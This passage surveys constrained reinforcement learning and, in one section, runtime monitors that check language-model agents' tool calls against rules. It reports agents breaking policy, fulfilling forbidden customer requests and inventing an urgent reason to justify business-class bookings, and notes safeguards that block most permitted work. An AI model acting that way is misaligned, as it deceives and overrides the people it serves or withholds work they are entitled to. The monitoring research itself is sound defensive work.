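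If the algorithm discounts costs, the update becomes $b_{t+1} = (b_t - c_t)/\gamma$. Unspent budget then grows at each step, because later costs count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the robot in the table would reach step 4 with about 0.52 left. The filter would still reject a cost of 1 but would accept a cost of 0.5.

The policy, like the filter, needs the remaining budget as an input. Two robots at the same junction, one with 6 units left and one with 2, may need to take different roads, and a policy whose only input is position can't distinguish them. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* finds that ordinary policies are insufficient and proves that, once the agent records its spending and takes only safe actions, the problem becomes a standard one without constraints. In the simplest case, the budget is a count. *Timing is Everything* (2022) caps how often an agent may intervene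 in a process and adds the number of interventions left to the state, so a cap of ten turns each original state into eleven, one for each number from zero to ten.

The conversion makes the budget visible at each step, but it doesn't remove the need to look ahead. Suppose the robot has 20 percent of its charge left, the next street uses 3 percent, and the way home from there uses 18. The robot can drive the street, but it will then have only 17 percent left and will stop short of the depot. If it can park without using charge, it still stays within the budget. A drone uses power even to hover, so it doesn't have this option, and its filter must check whether the combination of position and remaining charge is viable, in the sense of the stopping-distance example.

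### Sauté RL trains on the enlarged state

Sootla and colleagues built Sauté RL on this idea. It changes the environment and leaves the learning algorithm almost unchanged. A wrapper adds the remaining budget to the agent's observations. The agent receives its normal score while the budget lasts. Once the budget is overspent, the wrapper replaces that score with a fixed penalty of size $n$ at every later step.

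In the ideal version, $n$ is infinite. Sootla and colleagues prove that if some policy then achieves a finite score, the best such policy also solves the original problem and stays within the budget with probability one. They also prove that for any finite $n$, the best policy needs only the current state and the remaining budget, and that the best achievable values approach the ideal ones as $n$ grows. A computer has to use a finite $n$, so in practice the method gives the fourth action in the table a large but finite penalty instead of ruling it out.

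The choice of $n$ affected safety. On a double-pendulum balancing task, raising $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of test runs with unusually high cost. Such runs became more common again when $n$ was 10,000 or 100,000, which Sootla and colleagues attributed to numerical problems, since normal scores on the task lie between zero and one.

The researchers trained each method five times and tested the policies on 100 runs. On a simpler pendulum task, three standard algorithms stayed within the budget in every test run when wrapped with Sauté RL, while multiplier methods and CPO exceeded it in some. On the double pendulum, the older methods met the limit on average by staying under it from some starting positions and exceeding it from others. On a navigation task from Safety Gym, a few runs exceeded the budget even with Sauté RL. Sauté RL also offers no protection during training. Its poor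 results in the comparison by Tomilin and colleagues suggest that the theorem is a poor guide to what a network will learn on a hard task.

An owner can change the budget later without retraining the policy, because the budget is only the starting value of a number the policy observes. Policies trained with a budget of 60 performed about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, apart from a few runs that exceeded the budget. Policies trained with budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100 stayed within the budget more reliably.

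### Averages and small risks convert less well

Wachi and colleagues extend the conversion to limits on an average. Taking averages on both sides, they show that the average total is at most $d$ exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c_t] \le \mathbb{E}_\pi[b_t] \quad \text{for every } t.$$

The algebra is correct, but the thresholds on the right depend on the policy. Suppose the limit is an expected total of 3 over two steps. One policy might average 1 at the first step and 2 at the second, and another might average 2 and then 1. Both meet the limit, but no fixed pair of thresholds that adds up to 3 would allow both, and thresholds of 1.5 and 1.5 would reject both.

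A filter also cannot get the information it would need from the present trip alone. On the hill route, the delivery robot passes 10 units of wear before it gets home, and whether that is acceptable depends on how often it takes the river road on other trips. Wachi and colleagues class both conversions as transformations into per-step limits, but only the conversion for a strict budget gives a test that a machine can apply to the next action.

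A limit on the chance of ever failing converts only in one direction. The average number of unsafe steps, which is an upper bound on that chance, is simply the sum of the risks at each step. A designer can therefore divide a total allowance among the steps, and a policy that keeps within every share is certain to keep within the total. A policy that exceeds its shares may still be safe enough. With 100 steps and an independent risk of 1 percent at each, the sum is 100 percent, but the true chance of at least one failure is

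$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

Adding up the risks of each step gives a good approximation of the total risk when failures are rare and independent, but a large overestimate when they cluster. If the owner allows a total risk of 1 percent, each of the 100 steps gets 0.01 percent, and with independent failures the true total is about 0.995 percent. For policy B in the previous section, whose unsafe steps all fall on one trip in 100, the sum is 100 percent although only 1 percent of trips go wrong.

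### Rules about order

Many rules have no number to count down. "Delete a file only after someone has approved it" is about the order of events, and an agent can follow it by remembering whether approval has been given. Ashton (2020) makes the same point about laws in *What criminal and civil law tells us about Safe RL techniques*. A law against a sequence of actions becomes a law against a state once the state records whether the sequence has occurred. Recording more facts makes the state larger, and twenty independent yes-or-no facts have more than a million combinations.

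Engineers write such rules in *temporal logic*, which adds a few operators to "and", "or" and "not". For a session with finitely many steps, these operators have the following meanings.

| Written | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $G\,p$ | $p$ is true at every step from now on |
| $F\,p$ | $p$ is true now or at some later step |
| $X\,p$ | There is a next step, and $p$ is true at it |
| $p\;W\;q$ | $p$ stays true until $q$ happens, or to the end if $q$ never does |

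The deletion rule is then $\neg\text{delete}\;W\;\text{approve}$. A program can translate a formula like this into a small state machine, called a *monitor*, which reads events one at a time. This one has three states and starts in "not approved", where an approval moves it to "approved" and a deletion moves it to "violated". From "approved", no event leads to "violated". To enforce the rule, a filter checks each proposed action against the monitor and blocks any that would lead to "violated".

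Drawing the machine also shows details that are easy to miss when reading only the formula. The machine stays in "approved" once it gets there, so one approval permits any number of deletions. If the owner wants a fresh approval each time, the machine must return to "not approved" after every deletion. If approvals are for particular files, each file needs its own copy of the machine.

Some rules can't be turned into monitors. Ashton's examples include market rules against placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, and laws that forbid causing a state but not being in it. A trader's intention can't be determined from any event in a log, and whether an action caused a disorderly market depends on what would have happened without it.

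### Why blocking can't make an agent report

The rule "every deletion is eventually reported" looks similar to the approval rule. Its formula is $G(\text{delete} \to F\,\text{report})$, and its monitor has two states, "nothing owed" and "report owed", neither of which is a violation. However long the agent has delayed a report, it could still send it at the next step, so the monitor can never detect a violation during the session, and a filter that blocks only violations would never block anything.

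It could refuse every deletion, which keeps the rule at the cost of the task. Otherwise someone has to strengthen the rule:

| Rule | Formula | What the filter can do |
|---|---|---|
| Report eventually | $G(\text{delete} \to F\,\text{report})$ | Remind the agent, and refuse to close the session |
| Report next | $G(\text{delete} \to X\,\text{report})$ | Refuse every other action |
| Report within two actions | $G(\text{delete} \to X(\text{report} \lor X\,\text{report}))$ | Refuse every other action once one remains |

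Even the stricter versions only block every action except the report. An agent that stops acting never reaches a deadline counted in actions. To make sure the report goes out, the filter must be able to send it or hand the case to a person.

Deadlines in clock time arrive whether or not the agent acts, and meeting them can require an early start. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, enforce duties such as "reach the charger within the next minute" at every step of training. For one charger, their filter keeps the following slack from falling below zero:

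$$\tau - \frac{D + v_{\text{target}}\,\tau}{v_{\text{max}} - w_{\text{max}}},$$

where $\tau$ is the time left, $D$ the distance to the charger, $v_{\text{target}}$ the charger's top speed if it moves, $v_{\text{max}}$ the robot's top speed and $w_{\text{max}}$ the strongest disturbance. Suppose the delivery robot can drive at 2 metres per second, wind can slow it by 0.5, and the charger is on a van 60 metres away that can move at 0.3. With 50 seconds left, the van could get 15 metres farther away. Covering 75 metres at 1.5 metres per second takes 50 seconds, so the slack is zero and the robot must leave now. Until then it may explore as it likes.

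The calculation serves the same purpose as the car's stopping distance and relies on the same kind of assumptions. Yüksel and colleagues assume that the robot can immediately move in any direction and that the wind and the target's speed have known bounds. For a vehicle that has to turn first, the time needed would have to include the turn.

### Checking a language model's tool calls

The most active application of these ideas is currently in language-model agents that act by calling tools, such as a function that looks up an order or issues a refund. Each call is a distinct event with a name and arguments, so it is much easier to monitor than the motion of a robot arm.

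Rules that check each call separately miss violations that depend on earlier calls. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) constructed four examples in which every call is acceptable on its own. In one, the agent issues a refund before checking the policy. In another, it edits a file after a money-laundering check that should have frozen it. In the third, it makes a third transfer when the limit is two, and in the fourth, it sends a message without fresh confirmation after reading untrusted text. A guard with no memory misses all four by construction. Their system, ContrAgent, caught all four and raised no alarm on sequences that followed the rules.

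Several systems now check a proposed call against the history. *Sapien* (2026) describes the permitted sequences with a pattern language and allows a call only if the history plus that call could begin a permitted sequence. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, December 2025) introduces Agent-C, which does much the same with logic. Its rules require one call to come before or after another, and they can refer to the arguments, earlier results and the company's database. For instance, the agent may look up an order only if it has already successfully looked up the customer by email and that customer owns the order.

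When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the session record and passes the record and the rules to a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. If some continuation of the session could satisfy the rules, the call goes ahead. If not, Agent-C discards it and has the model try again. If Agent-C has access to the model's token probabilities, it can return to the start of the call without reprocessing the whole conversation. After a set number of failed attempts, it records an error and lets the model continue from there.

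Kamath and colleagues prove that a session that has complied so far stays compliant after any call Agent-C allows. For duties not yet performed, "compliant" means only that the agent can still perform them. When the model tries to finish, the solver checks again, and if a duty is outstanding, the session ends with an error mark. A second theorem covers sessions that end without that mark. An unreported deletion therefore shows up in the record, but Agent-C doesn't prevent it. Its "after" rules also can't refer to the results of future calls, so they can require the agent to call the reporting tool but can't require that the report arrive.

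ContrAgent uses monitors instead of a solver. Each of its contracts has two formulas, one for what the agent must do and one for what it may assume about its surroundings, such as a policy service that returns valid data. For example, if approval has been given and the limit is \$42, a proposed refund of \$50 makes the contract fail before any money moves. The agent then receives a message naming the contract and, where possible, the call to make instead. If a duty has no deadline, ContrAgent reminds the agent at the end of the session and marks the contract as failed if the duty is still open.

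ContrAgent stores the part of each formula that remains to be satisfied and updates it after every event, so the work per call doesn't grow with the length of the session. In a test on customer-service procedures, the median check took about a tenth of a millisecond. Because ContrAgent doesn't reread the whole session at each call, it may report a permanent violation some steps after it became unavoidable, as a one-step check does with the car and the wall, but it never reports one wrongly.

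### Compliance and task success

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in which another model plays the customer. The table gives the share of tasks in which the agent followed the policy, and the share in which it also completed the task.

| Model | Tasks | Policy kept, without and with Agent-C | Also completed, without and with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retail | 93.0%, 100% | 76.5%, 80.5% |
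| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 70.0%, 100% | 42.0%, 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | Retail | 91.9%, 100% | 71.0%, 73.6% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 71.3%, 100% | 38.0%, 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Retail | 37.7%, 100% | 25.5%, 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Airline | 35.3%, 100% | 17.3%, 35.8% |

Given the theorem, the perfect scores are expected. A filter could also have kept the policy by refusing everything, so the last column is more informative. Its gains are small for the stronger models and large for Qwen3-32B, which broke the rules in most tasks without help. AgentSpec, an earlier system that checks hand-written rules when certain events occur, raised the same model's compliance to 84 percent on the retail tasks and 79 percent on the airline tasks. With AgentSpec, the model completed 38.7 percent of the airline tasks, slightly more than with Agent-C. Agent-C slowed Qwen3-32B from an average of 333 seconds per task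 to 480.

The difference was greater when customers tried to get something forbidden. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 5 of 17 retail cases on its own and in none with Agent-C. All these models are from 2025, and newer ones may benefit less from Agent-C.

The checks are no more reliable than the event records they use. For rules that require the customer's consent, Kamath and colleagues gave the agent a tool to record it. The solver can confirm that the agent called this tool before the refund, but not that the customer consented. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) requires well-kept records for any rule that depends on history.

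Xiao and colleagues ran ContrAgent on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven fields. The written procedure permits some of the tasks and forbids others. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent and gave it 40 tasks per field.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure written into the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
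| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

Three of the four methods are about equally safe, but they differ in how much legitimate work they stop. The prompt did worst on long procedures. With the prompt, the agent completed 87 percent of permitted tasks when there were one or two rules, but only 18 percent when there were ten or more. With ContrAgent, it completed at least 77 percent regardless of the number of rules. When Xiao and colleagues switched to a weaker model, the prompt blocked only 45 percent of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98 percent because its verdict doesn't depend on the model it supervises.

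In a second test, the same contracts flagged about 75 percent of 5,435 known unsafe sessions recorded from 23 models, so 98 percent shouldn't be taken as the share of all violations that such a library would catch. Correcting the most important input to the monitors, the record of whether the final action had succeeded, raised the share flagged by only 0.3 percentage points. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the monitors processed the events correctly and that the library had no rule for the violations they missed. False alarms were rare, below 1 percent of safe sessions for 19 of the models.

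### Telling the agent what to do next

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents repeatedly retried the same blocked call under filters that only refuse. In a travel-booking task, agents without a filter often invented an urgent reason to justify business class, or never booked anything. The paper's filter keeps a list of open duties, such as a booking the customer requested but no airline has confirmed. It doesn't let the agent end the session while a duty is open, unless the agent has reached a limit on the number of calls. After each call, the filter also names a next call that would make progress.

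To find such calls, Anand and colleagues turn the rules into a game between the agent and its environment. The agent chooses a call, the environment determines the result, and each position records what the rules still require. Solving the game in advance identifies which calls break a rule now or make a later violation unavoidable, and which bring an unfinished duty closer to completion. This is the same idea as the viable set, except that the agent must allow for different tool results instead of gusts of wind.

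They count a task as reliable only if the agent succeeds in all five attempts. On four sets of tasks, the filter raised the reliable share for GPT-5.4 mini from 62 to 77 percent, from 49 to 63, from 21 to 40 and from 34 to 61. For another model, Gemma 4, they also tried AgentSpec with rules produced by their own pipeline. On one set, Gemma 4 was reliable on 51 percent of tasks by itself, 62 percent with AgentSpec and 72 percent with the new filter. With 47 tasks and a standard error of about 7 points, the difference between AgentSpec and the new filter is suggestive at best.

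A language model supplies some of the filter's facts by turning the customer's request and any plain-text tool results into labels such as "distance at least 500 km". Another model translates the company's manual into formulas, which are repeatedly checked against the manual using generated test cases. Anand and colleagues say that passing these tests doesn't prove the translation correct. Once both translations are done, the same labels and history always produce the same verdict, so an auditor can replay a refusal exactly. The replay doesn't show whether the first model labeled the request correctly, for example whether the customer really had no urgent reason to fly business class.

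## Can a penalty in the reward replace a constraint?

A penalty works with any standard learning algorithm, whereas budgets, filters and monitors all need extra components. However, no fixed penalty weight can guarantee that the delivery robot takes the hill route on exactly a third of its trips. This is surprising because the theory at first seems to imply that such a weight should exist.

### The best case for penalties

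For the two routes, the best constrained policy earned 8, and the penalised problem had the same value at a weight of 0.5. The difference between these two values is called the *duality gap*. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain et al., 2019) proves that the gap is zero for a general class of policies and close to zero for sufficiently flexible neural networks.

It follows that at the right weight $\lambda^*$, the best constrained policy $\pi^*$ is also a best policy for the penalised reward. Since $\pi^*$ keeps its cost $J_c$ within the limit $d$,

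$$J_r(\pi^*) - \lambda^*\big(J_c(\pi^*) - d\big) \;\ge\; J_r(\pi^*).$$

The left side is the penalised score of $\pi^*$. If there is no gap, no policy can score more than $J_r(\pi^*)$, so $\pi^*$ scores exactly that and has the highest score, possibly tied with other policies. Paternain and colleagues conclude that constraints and hand-set weights give the same set of best trade-offs between reward and cost.

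The result can fail if the designer is unsure how the environment works. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability may lie anywhere between two bounds and the policy must allow for the worst case. The duality gap is above zero in this example and disappears when the bounds coincide.

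### A risk worth taking 30 percent of the time

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a risky act, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and a safe act with neither. Its cost may average at most 0.3 per choice. The best policy takes the risk 30 percent of the time and earns 0.3 on average. If $\theta$ is the chance of taking the risk, the penalised reward averages

$$\theta - \lambda\theta = (1-\lambda)\,\theta.$$

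With a weight below 1, the agent does best by always taking the risk, and with a weight above 1, by never taking it. At exactly 1, every value of $\theta$ scores zero. The 30 percent policy is then optimal, as the theorem guarantees, but so are always taking the risk and never taking it, so nothing in the reward steers a learning algorithm towards the 30 percent policy. The right weight doesn't depend on the limit, and would still be 1 if the owner lowered the limit to 0.1.

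Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) prove in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that every best constrained policy maximises the penalised reward at the right weights. But for some problems, no weights guarantee that a policy maximising the penalised reward is a best constrained policy. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much as possible of the rest in a corridor between them. It can do this by choosing at random between the two moves open to it at each step. With both weights below 1, the trained agent spends half its time in the corridor, which is too much. If the weights differ and the higher one is above 1, the agent stays in the region with the higher weight for ever. If both weights equal 1, every policy scores the same.

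Such ties are probably common. A problem with a single fixed reward always has a best policy that doesn't randomise, but a constrained problem often has no such policy. When the constrained problem requires randomness, the right weight must therefore produce a tie. Csaba Szepesvári makes the same argument in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* and compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice can expect the same winnings from any strategy. But unless she also plays each move a third of the time, Bob can change his strategy and exploit her. Similarly, an agent that takes the risk half the time scores as well as any other at a weight of 1, but its average cost of 0.5 would make an adjustable weight rise. The weight stays the same only if the agent takes the risk 30 percent of the time.

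Szepesvári also notes that a finite problem with $n$ constraints always has a best policy that randomises in at most $n$ states, so the difficulty should not be exaggerated. With one constraint, the robot may need to randomise at only one junction, although that junction could matter a great deal.

### Rules that allow no failures

The agent doesn't need to randomise when the allowed risk is zero, because it only has to choose the best action among those that keep it in a viable state. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that a finite penalty for failure can then replace the constraint. With that penalty or any larger one, every policy that maximises the penalised reward is optimal among the safe policies.

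The proof assumes that the environment is deterministic, rewards are bounded and the agent starts in a viable state. It also assumes that once failure is unavoidable, it happens within some fixed number of steps $T$. A penalty is large enough if it exceeds

$$p^* = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}\left[\,R\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{out}} - R_{\text{in}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right].$$

Here $R$ is the highest reward per step in a state that is not viable, so the first term bounds what the agent could collect on its way to failure. $R_{\text{out}}$ is the highest reward for any action that leads to a non-viable state, and $R_{\text{in}}$ is the lowest for any action that leads to a viable one. $V_{\min}$ is the least that the best safe policy earns from any viable starting state. The division by $\gamma^T$ is needed because discounting shrinks the penalty, which may arrive $T$ steps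 late.

Deterring a short-sighted agent therefore takes a very large penalty. In one example from Massiani and colleagues, a robot loses 1 point per second on a shelf until it reaches the far end, up to five seconds away. If it drives off the near edge, it gains 1 point per second during a one-second fall, then breaks on landing. If the robot's discounting shrinks a reward one second away to 37 percent, the penalty needed under their formula for this case is about 4.4. If the same shrinkage happens within a tenth of a second, the penalty needed is about 4,400. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise penalising the earliest event that makes failure certain, which for the delivery robot is entering the narrow ramp.

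How large the penalty must be also depends on the rest of the reward. In a simplified satellite problem, where the satellite must neither crash nor leave radio range, any positive penalty was enough when the only reward was for reaching the target orbit. Adding a reward for being near the right height, whatever the satellite's speed, raised the minimum penalty to 111. When the reward was instead lowered for high speed and for using the thruster, the minimum was 136.

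Massiani and colleagues expect the result to extend to random disturbances if some states remain safe in the worst case. If none do, the designer has to accept some risk, and a fixed penalty has the same weakness as in the 30 percent example. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty works for neural networks, whose estimates for safe and unsafe states affect each other. Sootla and colleagues also saw safety get worse again at the largest penalties they tried, although very large penalties are harmless in theory.

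### Weights that keep changing

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve the problem of ties by making the multiplier part of the state. During training, the agent learns a good policy for each of many multipliers. After training, a program keeps adjusting the multiplier based on recent costs, and the agent switches policies to match.

In the 30 percent example, suppose the program updates the weight after every act with a step size of 0.1. A risky act raises the weight by 0.07 and a safe act lowers it by 0.03. The weight can stay near 1 only if three acts in ten are risky, so the agent keeps to the limit in the long run without choosing at random. The weight records past excesses over the limit. But if it starts at zero, the agent takes 15 risks in a row before the weight first exceeds 1.

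Their theorem therefore covers only long-run averages. It guarantees that these averages meet every limit with probability one if some policy can meet all the limits with some margin, rewards are bounded, and each measuring period gives an unbiased estimate. In a test with four regions to monitor, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. But the theorem requires the weight to keep changing, so the guarantee no longer holds if an engineer freezes the weight when the robot ships.

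A penalty can also depend directly on the running cost. In the ideal version of Sauté RL, the penalty is infinite once the budget runs out. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) instead sets each step's penalty to the change in a smooth function of the running cost. This way, no single penalty can be very large, and the penalties over a run add up to the function's final value minus its starting value. That makes it possible to bound both the reward lost and the violations.

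An earlier test suggests that the memory and the penalty are both useful. In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023), an agent in a grid world performed well and stayed within its limit only when it had both. In a highway simulation, an agent with only the memory was safe but too cautious.

### Can one reward express every goal?

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that any goal can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. Szepesvári concludes that constraints on averages make the hypothesis look too narrow.

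*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out exactly when the hypothesis holds. It describes a goal as a ranking of possible histories and of gambles between them. A single reward that depends only on the latest step can express this ranking if and only if the ranking meets five conditions. Four are the standard conditions for rational choice under uncertainty. The fifth is roughly that adding the same event to the start of two histories must multiply the difference in their value by a fixed discount.

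Constraints can violate two of the standard conditions. One is *independence*, which requires that someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to a coin flip between a banana and chocolate. Bowling and colleagues give a counterexample with four histories, and the 30 percent limit is another. Under the limit, taking the risk 30 percent of the time ranks above always taking it, because always taking it exceeds the limit. But if the agent follows each policy only 30 percent of the time and otherwise takes the safe act, it takes the risk 9 percent of the time with the first policy and 30 percent with the second. Both mixtures are allowed, and the second earns more, so the ranking reverses.

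The other condition is *continuity*: if one policy is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the first and third must be exactly as good as the second. The 30 percent policy is better than a 10 percent policy, which is better than always taking the risk. But mixing even the smallest chance of always taking the risk into the 30 percent policy puts it over the limit, which makes it worse than the 10 percent policy. This ranking violates continuity because no mixture of the 30 percent policy and always taking the risk is exactly as good as the 10 percent policy.

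Szepesvári treats such constraints as a problem for the hypothesis, while Bowling and colleagues treat them as falling outside what they mean by a goal. They don't disagree about the mathematics, but it remains open whether an owner could reasonably have such a ranking. It is hard to see why an owner would have one for drivetrain wear if each unit costs the same to repair. A price per unit would then describe the owner's interests better than a limit of 10. A legal limit on average emissions is different, because going slightly over it is unlawful.

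The hypothesis holds for more goals if the reward can change during training. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) shows that a fixed reward can't express a broad class of goals that includes constrained problems. It then recasts these goals as a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other keeps changing the reward.

### Choosing a weight in practice

Even where a suitable fixed weight exists, it depends on how the environment responds to the agent's actions, which the designer usually doesn't know. Suppose the weight in the 30 percent example is 1.5, so the agent never takes the risk. Road repairs then halve the average damage from a risky act. The penalised reward of the risky act is now $1 - 1.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, so an agent retrained with the same weight always takes the risk. Its average cost rises from zero to 0.5, which is over the limit of 0.3. Under the constraint,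 the agent could take the risk up to 60 percent of the time and stay within the limit.

Another objection is that an agent must receive a penalty before it can learn from it. Kushwaha and colleagues contrast penalties for collisions with constraints that should prevent every collision, even during learning. The objection is serious for a robot on a public street, but it applies equally to constraints that an algorithm enforces through a multiplier. A filter can avoid the first collision only because someone has already supplied a model, a safe fallback or earlier data.

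Adjusting the penalty weight automatically avoids the search for the right value but can cause oscillation. Szepesvári attributes part of the oscillation to how fast the policy is updated relative to the weight. Most published methods that use different speeds update the policy quickly and the weight slowly. In an example with two actions, this made the policy swing between its extremes indefinitely. With the speeds reversed, the policy settled on the right mixture of the two actions, though slowly and with some oscillation. As of 2020, Szepesvári had not seen a complete proof that the reversed version works in general.

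Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, object that multipliers respond only after a violation. This is somewhat overstated, since a positive multiplier also charges for costs below the limit, but multipliers do react late. Their alternative is a penalty on the policy's average cost that grows steeply as the cost approaches the limit. Very close to the limit and beyond it, the penalty becomes a straight line, so it remains finite. In the 30 percent example, the agent would maximise

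$$\theta + \frac{1}{k}\log(0.3 - \theta),$$

where a larger $k$ makes the penalty weaker until the agent is very near the limit. The best choice is $\theta = 0.3 - 1/k$, which is 25 percent for $k = 20$ and 29 percent for $k = 100$. Unlike a fixed weight, this penalty singles out one policy, and that policy is close to the right one. It can do so because it applies to the average over all choices instead of to each act, and because the limit of 0.3 is still in the formula.

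Yang and colleagues prove that the duality gap is at most the number of constraints divided by $k$, plus a term for a bonus that guides exploration near the limit. Without the bonus, the loss in the example is exactly $1/k$. In their experiments, they report fewer constraint violations and stable training.

### Tasks made only of constraints

*Constraints as Rewards* (Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues, 2025) instead replaces the reward with constraints, setting the reward itself to zero. A robot with six telescopic legs with wheels had to stand up from a random pose, and five kinds of constraint described the task. The legs must end up within a thousandth of a radian or metre of their target positions, the robot must not fall, its body must not touch the floor, no hip joint may turn faster than 2 radians per second, and the body must finish level.

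For comparison, they wrote five ordinary reward functions, each combining a reward or penalty for the robot's pose with a penalty for falling. None of the resulting policies reached the upright pose in simulation, but a policy trained only on the constraints for final pose and falling did. The policy trained with all five kinds of constraint worked on the real robot from all 19 starting poses they tried.

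Each added constraint mostly improved the behavior it targeted. Limiting joint speed cut the legs' maximum swing speed from 8.9 to 1.1 radians per second. Requiring the robot to finish level reduced its final tilt from about 4 degrees to less than a tenth of a degree. Even with the full set of constraints, there were still some violations, as the body touched the floor in a small share of cases.

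Ishihara and colleagues leave open the possibility that a reward function could solve the task. Their method also trains the agent on a weighted sum of the constraint terms, with an algorithm adjusting the weights, so at any moment the agent is maximising an ordinary reward. The experiment may therefore be as much evidence for adjusting weights automatically as for using constraints. The algorithm also mattered, since PPO-Lagrangian failed to learn the task under the same approach. They add that a goal such as walking as fast as possible is hard to write as a constraint and would probably still need a reward.

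## What can an auditor learn from a penalty term?

Suppose the code for a self-driving car awards 10 points for a successful trip, deducts 20 for a crash and gives nothing for staying parked. The code sets no limit on crashes, but an auditor can still calculate how much crash risk these values allow, using a test that Knox, Allievi and colleagues describe in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021).

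### The indifference test

If the car crashes on a share $q$ of its trips, driving scores $10(1-q) - 20q$ on average. This equals zero, the score for staying parked, when $q$ is one third. A car that crashes on 30 percent of its trips still averages 1 point, so it scores higher by driving than by staying parked.

The same calculation can be run backwards. If success earns $R$ and the owner would rather keep the car parked than accept a crash rate above $q$, the crash penalty must be

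$$C = R\,\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

For a limit of one crash in 10,000 trips, the penalty is $10 \times 9{,}999 = 99{,}990$, about 5,000 times the figure in the code.

Knox and colleagues convert the result into distance per crash, which is easier to compare with human driving. They assume that a crash happens halfway through a trip. If one trip in three ends in a crash, there are two full trips and one half trip for each crash. With trips of 10 kilometres, that is one crash every 25 kilometres.

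The test identifies the worst driving that would still score better than not driving. It doesn't predict how the trained car will drive. The agent still loses 30 points if it crashes instead of arriving, so it has a reason to avoid every crash it can avoid without giving up much reward. The test matters most when the agent can't drive well, for example on ice, and the safe choice is to stay at home.

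### Nineteen papers on driving

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, most of them from leading robotics and machine learning venues. They studied ten in detail, and nine of those had reward functions that allowed the test.

They began with an easier comparison, between staying parked and driving halfway before crashing. Seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher. Rewards for progress can easily have this effect. If a car earns 1 point per 100 metres and loses 20 for a crash, then crashing after 5 kilometres scores 30 points more than staying parked.

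The other two reward functions ranked the crash below staying parked but tolerated far too many crashes. Knox and colleagues roughly estimated the crash rate of a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as that teenager and still score better than a parked one. One of the tasks was a racing video game, which shouldn't be held to public-road standards. All the papers are at least five years old, so they are evidence about how researchers wrote rewards then, not about cars on the road now.

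These reward functions had passed peer review, apparently without anyone noticing what they implied. The design process may explain why. All eight teams that described their process wrote a weighted sum and adjusted it by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably. This tests one agent's behaviour in the situations tried, but it doesn't require anyone to ask what the weights mean.

But Knox and colleagues found the flaws with a few lines of arithmetic, without examining any neural networks. A hand-set penalty can therefore be audited well, as long as the auditor has all the numbers. Only one of the ten papers fully stated its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode. For the other nine, Knox and colleagues had to write to the authors.

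The missing details can reverse the auditor's conclusion. Suppose a fallen tree blocks the road, the car loses 0.1 points for every second it stands still, and it loses 20 points if it crashes, which ends the episode. Waiting 200 seconds loses as many points as driving into the tree. If the wait will be longer than that, crashing scores better, even though the auditor reads the same 20-point crash penalty.

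With a penalty of 99,990, an agent that crashes often at first may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen and suggest starting with a small penalty, then raising it to its true value as the agent improves. An auditor would then need the final weight and evidence that training had reached it.

### What later reward functions add

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found many of the same problems. Most papers they reviewed added the reward terms together, which gave safety no priority over progress or comfort. The only method they found for validating a reward function was the set of manual checks by Knox and colleagues. They doubt that anyone can carry out all of these by hand in a domain as complex as driving, especially the check for behaviour that the reward encourages by accident.

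The arithmetic can also mislead, as a more recent example shows. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses a reward of 25 for success and a penalty of 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. On those two numbers alone, the average score stays above zero as long as the car hits someone on fewer than 62.5 percent of its trips. But safe reinforcement learning often limits collisions through a separate cost as well, in which case the reward covers only part of the safety requirement. Before drawing any conclusion from the 62.5 percent, an auditor would have to find every other place where the code penalizes or limits collisions.

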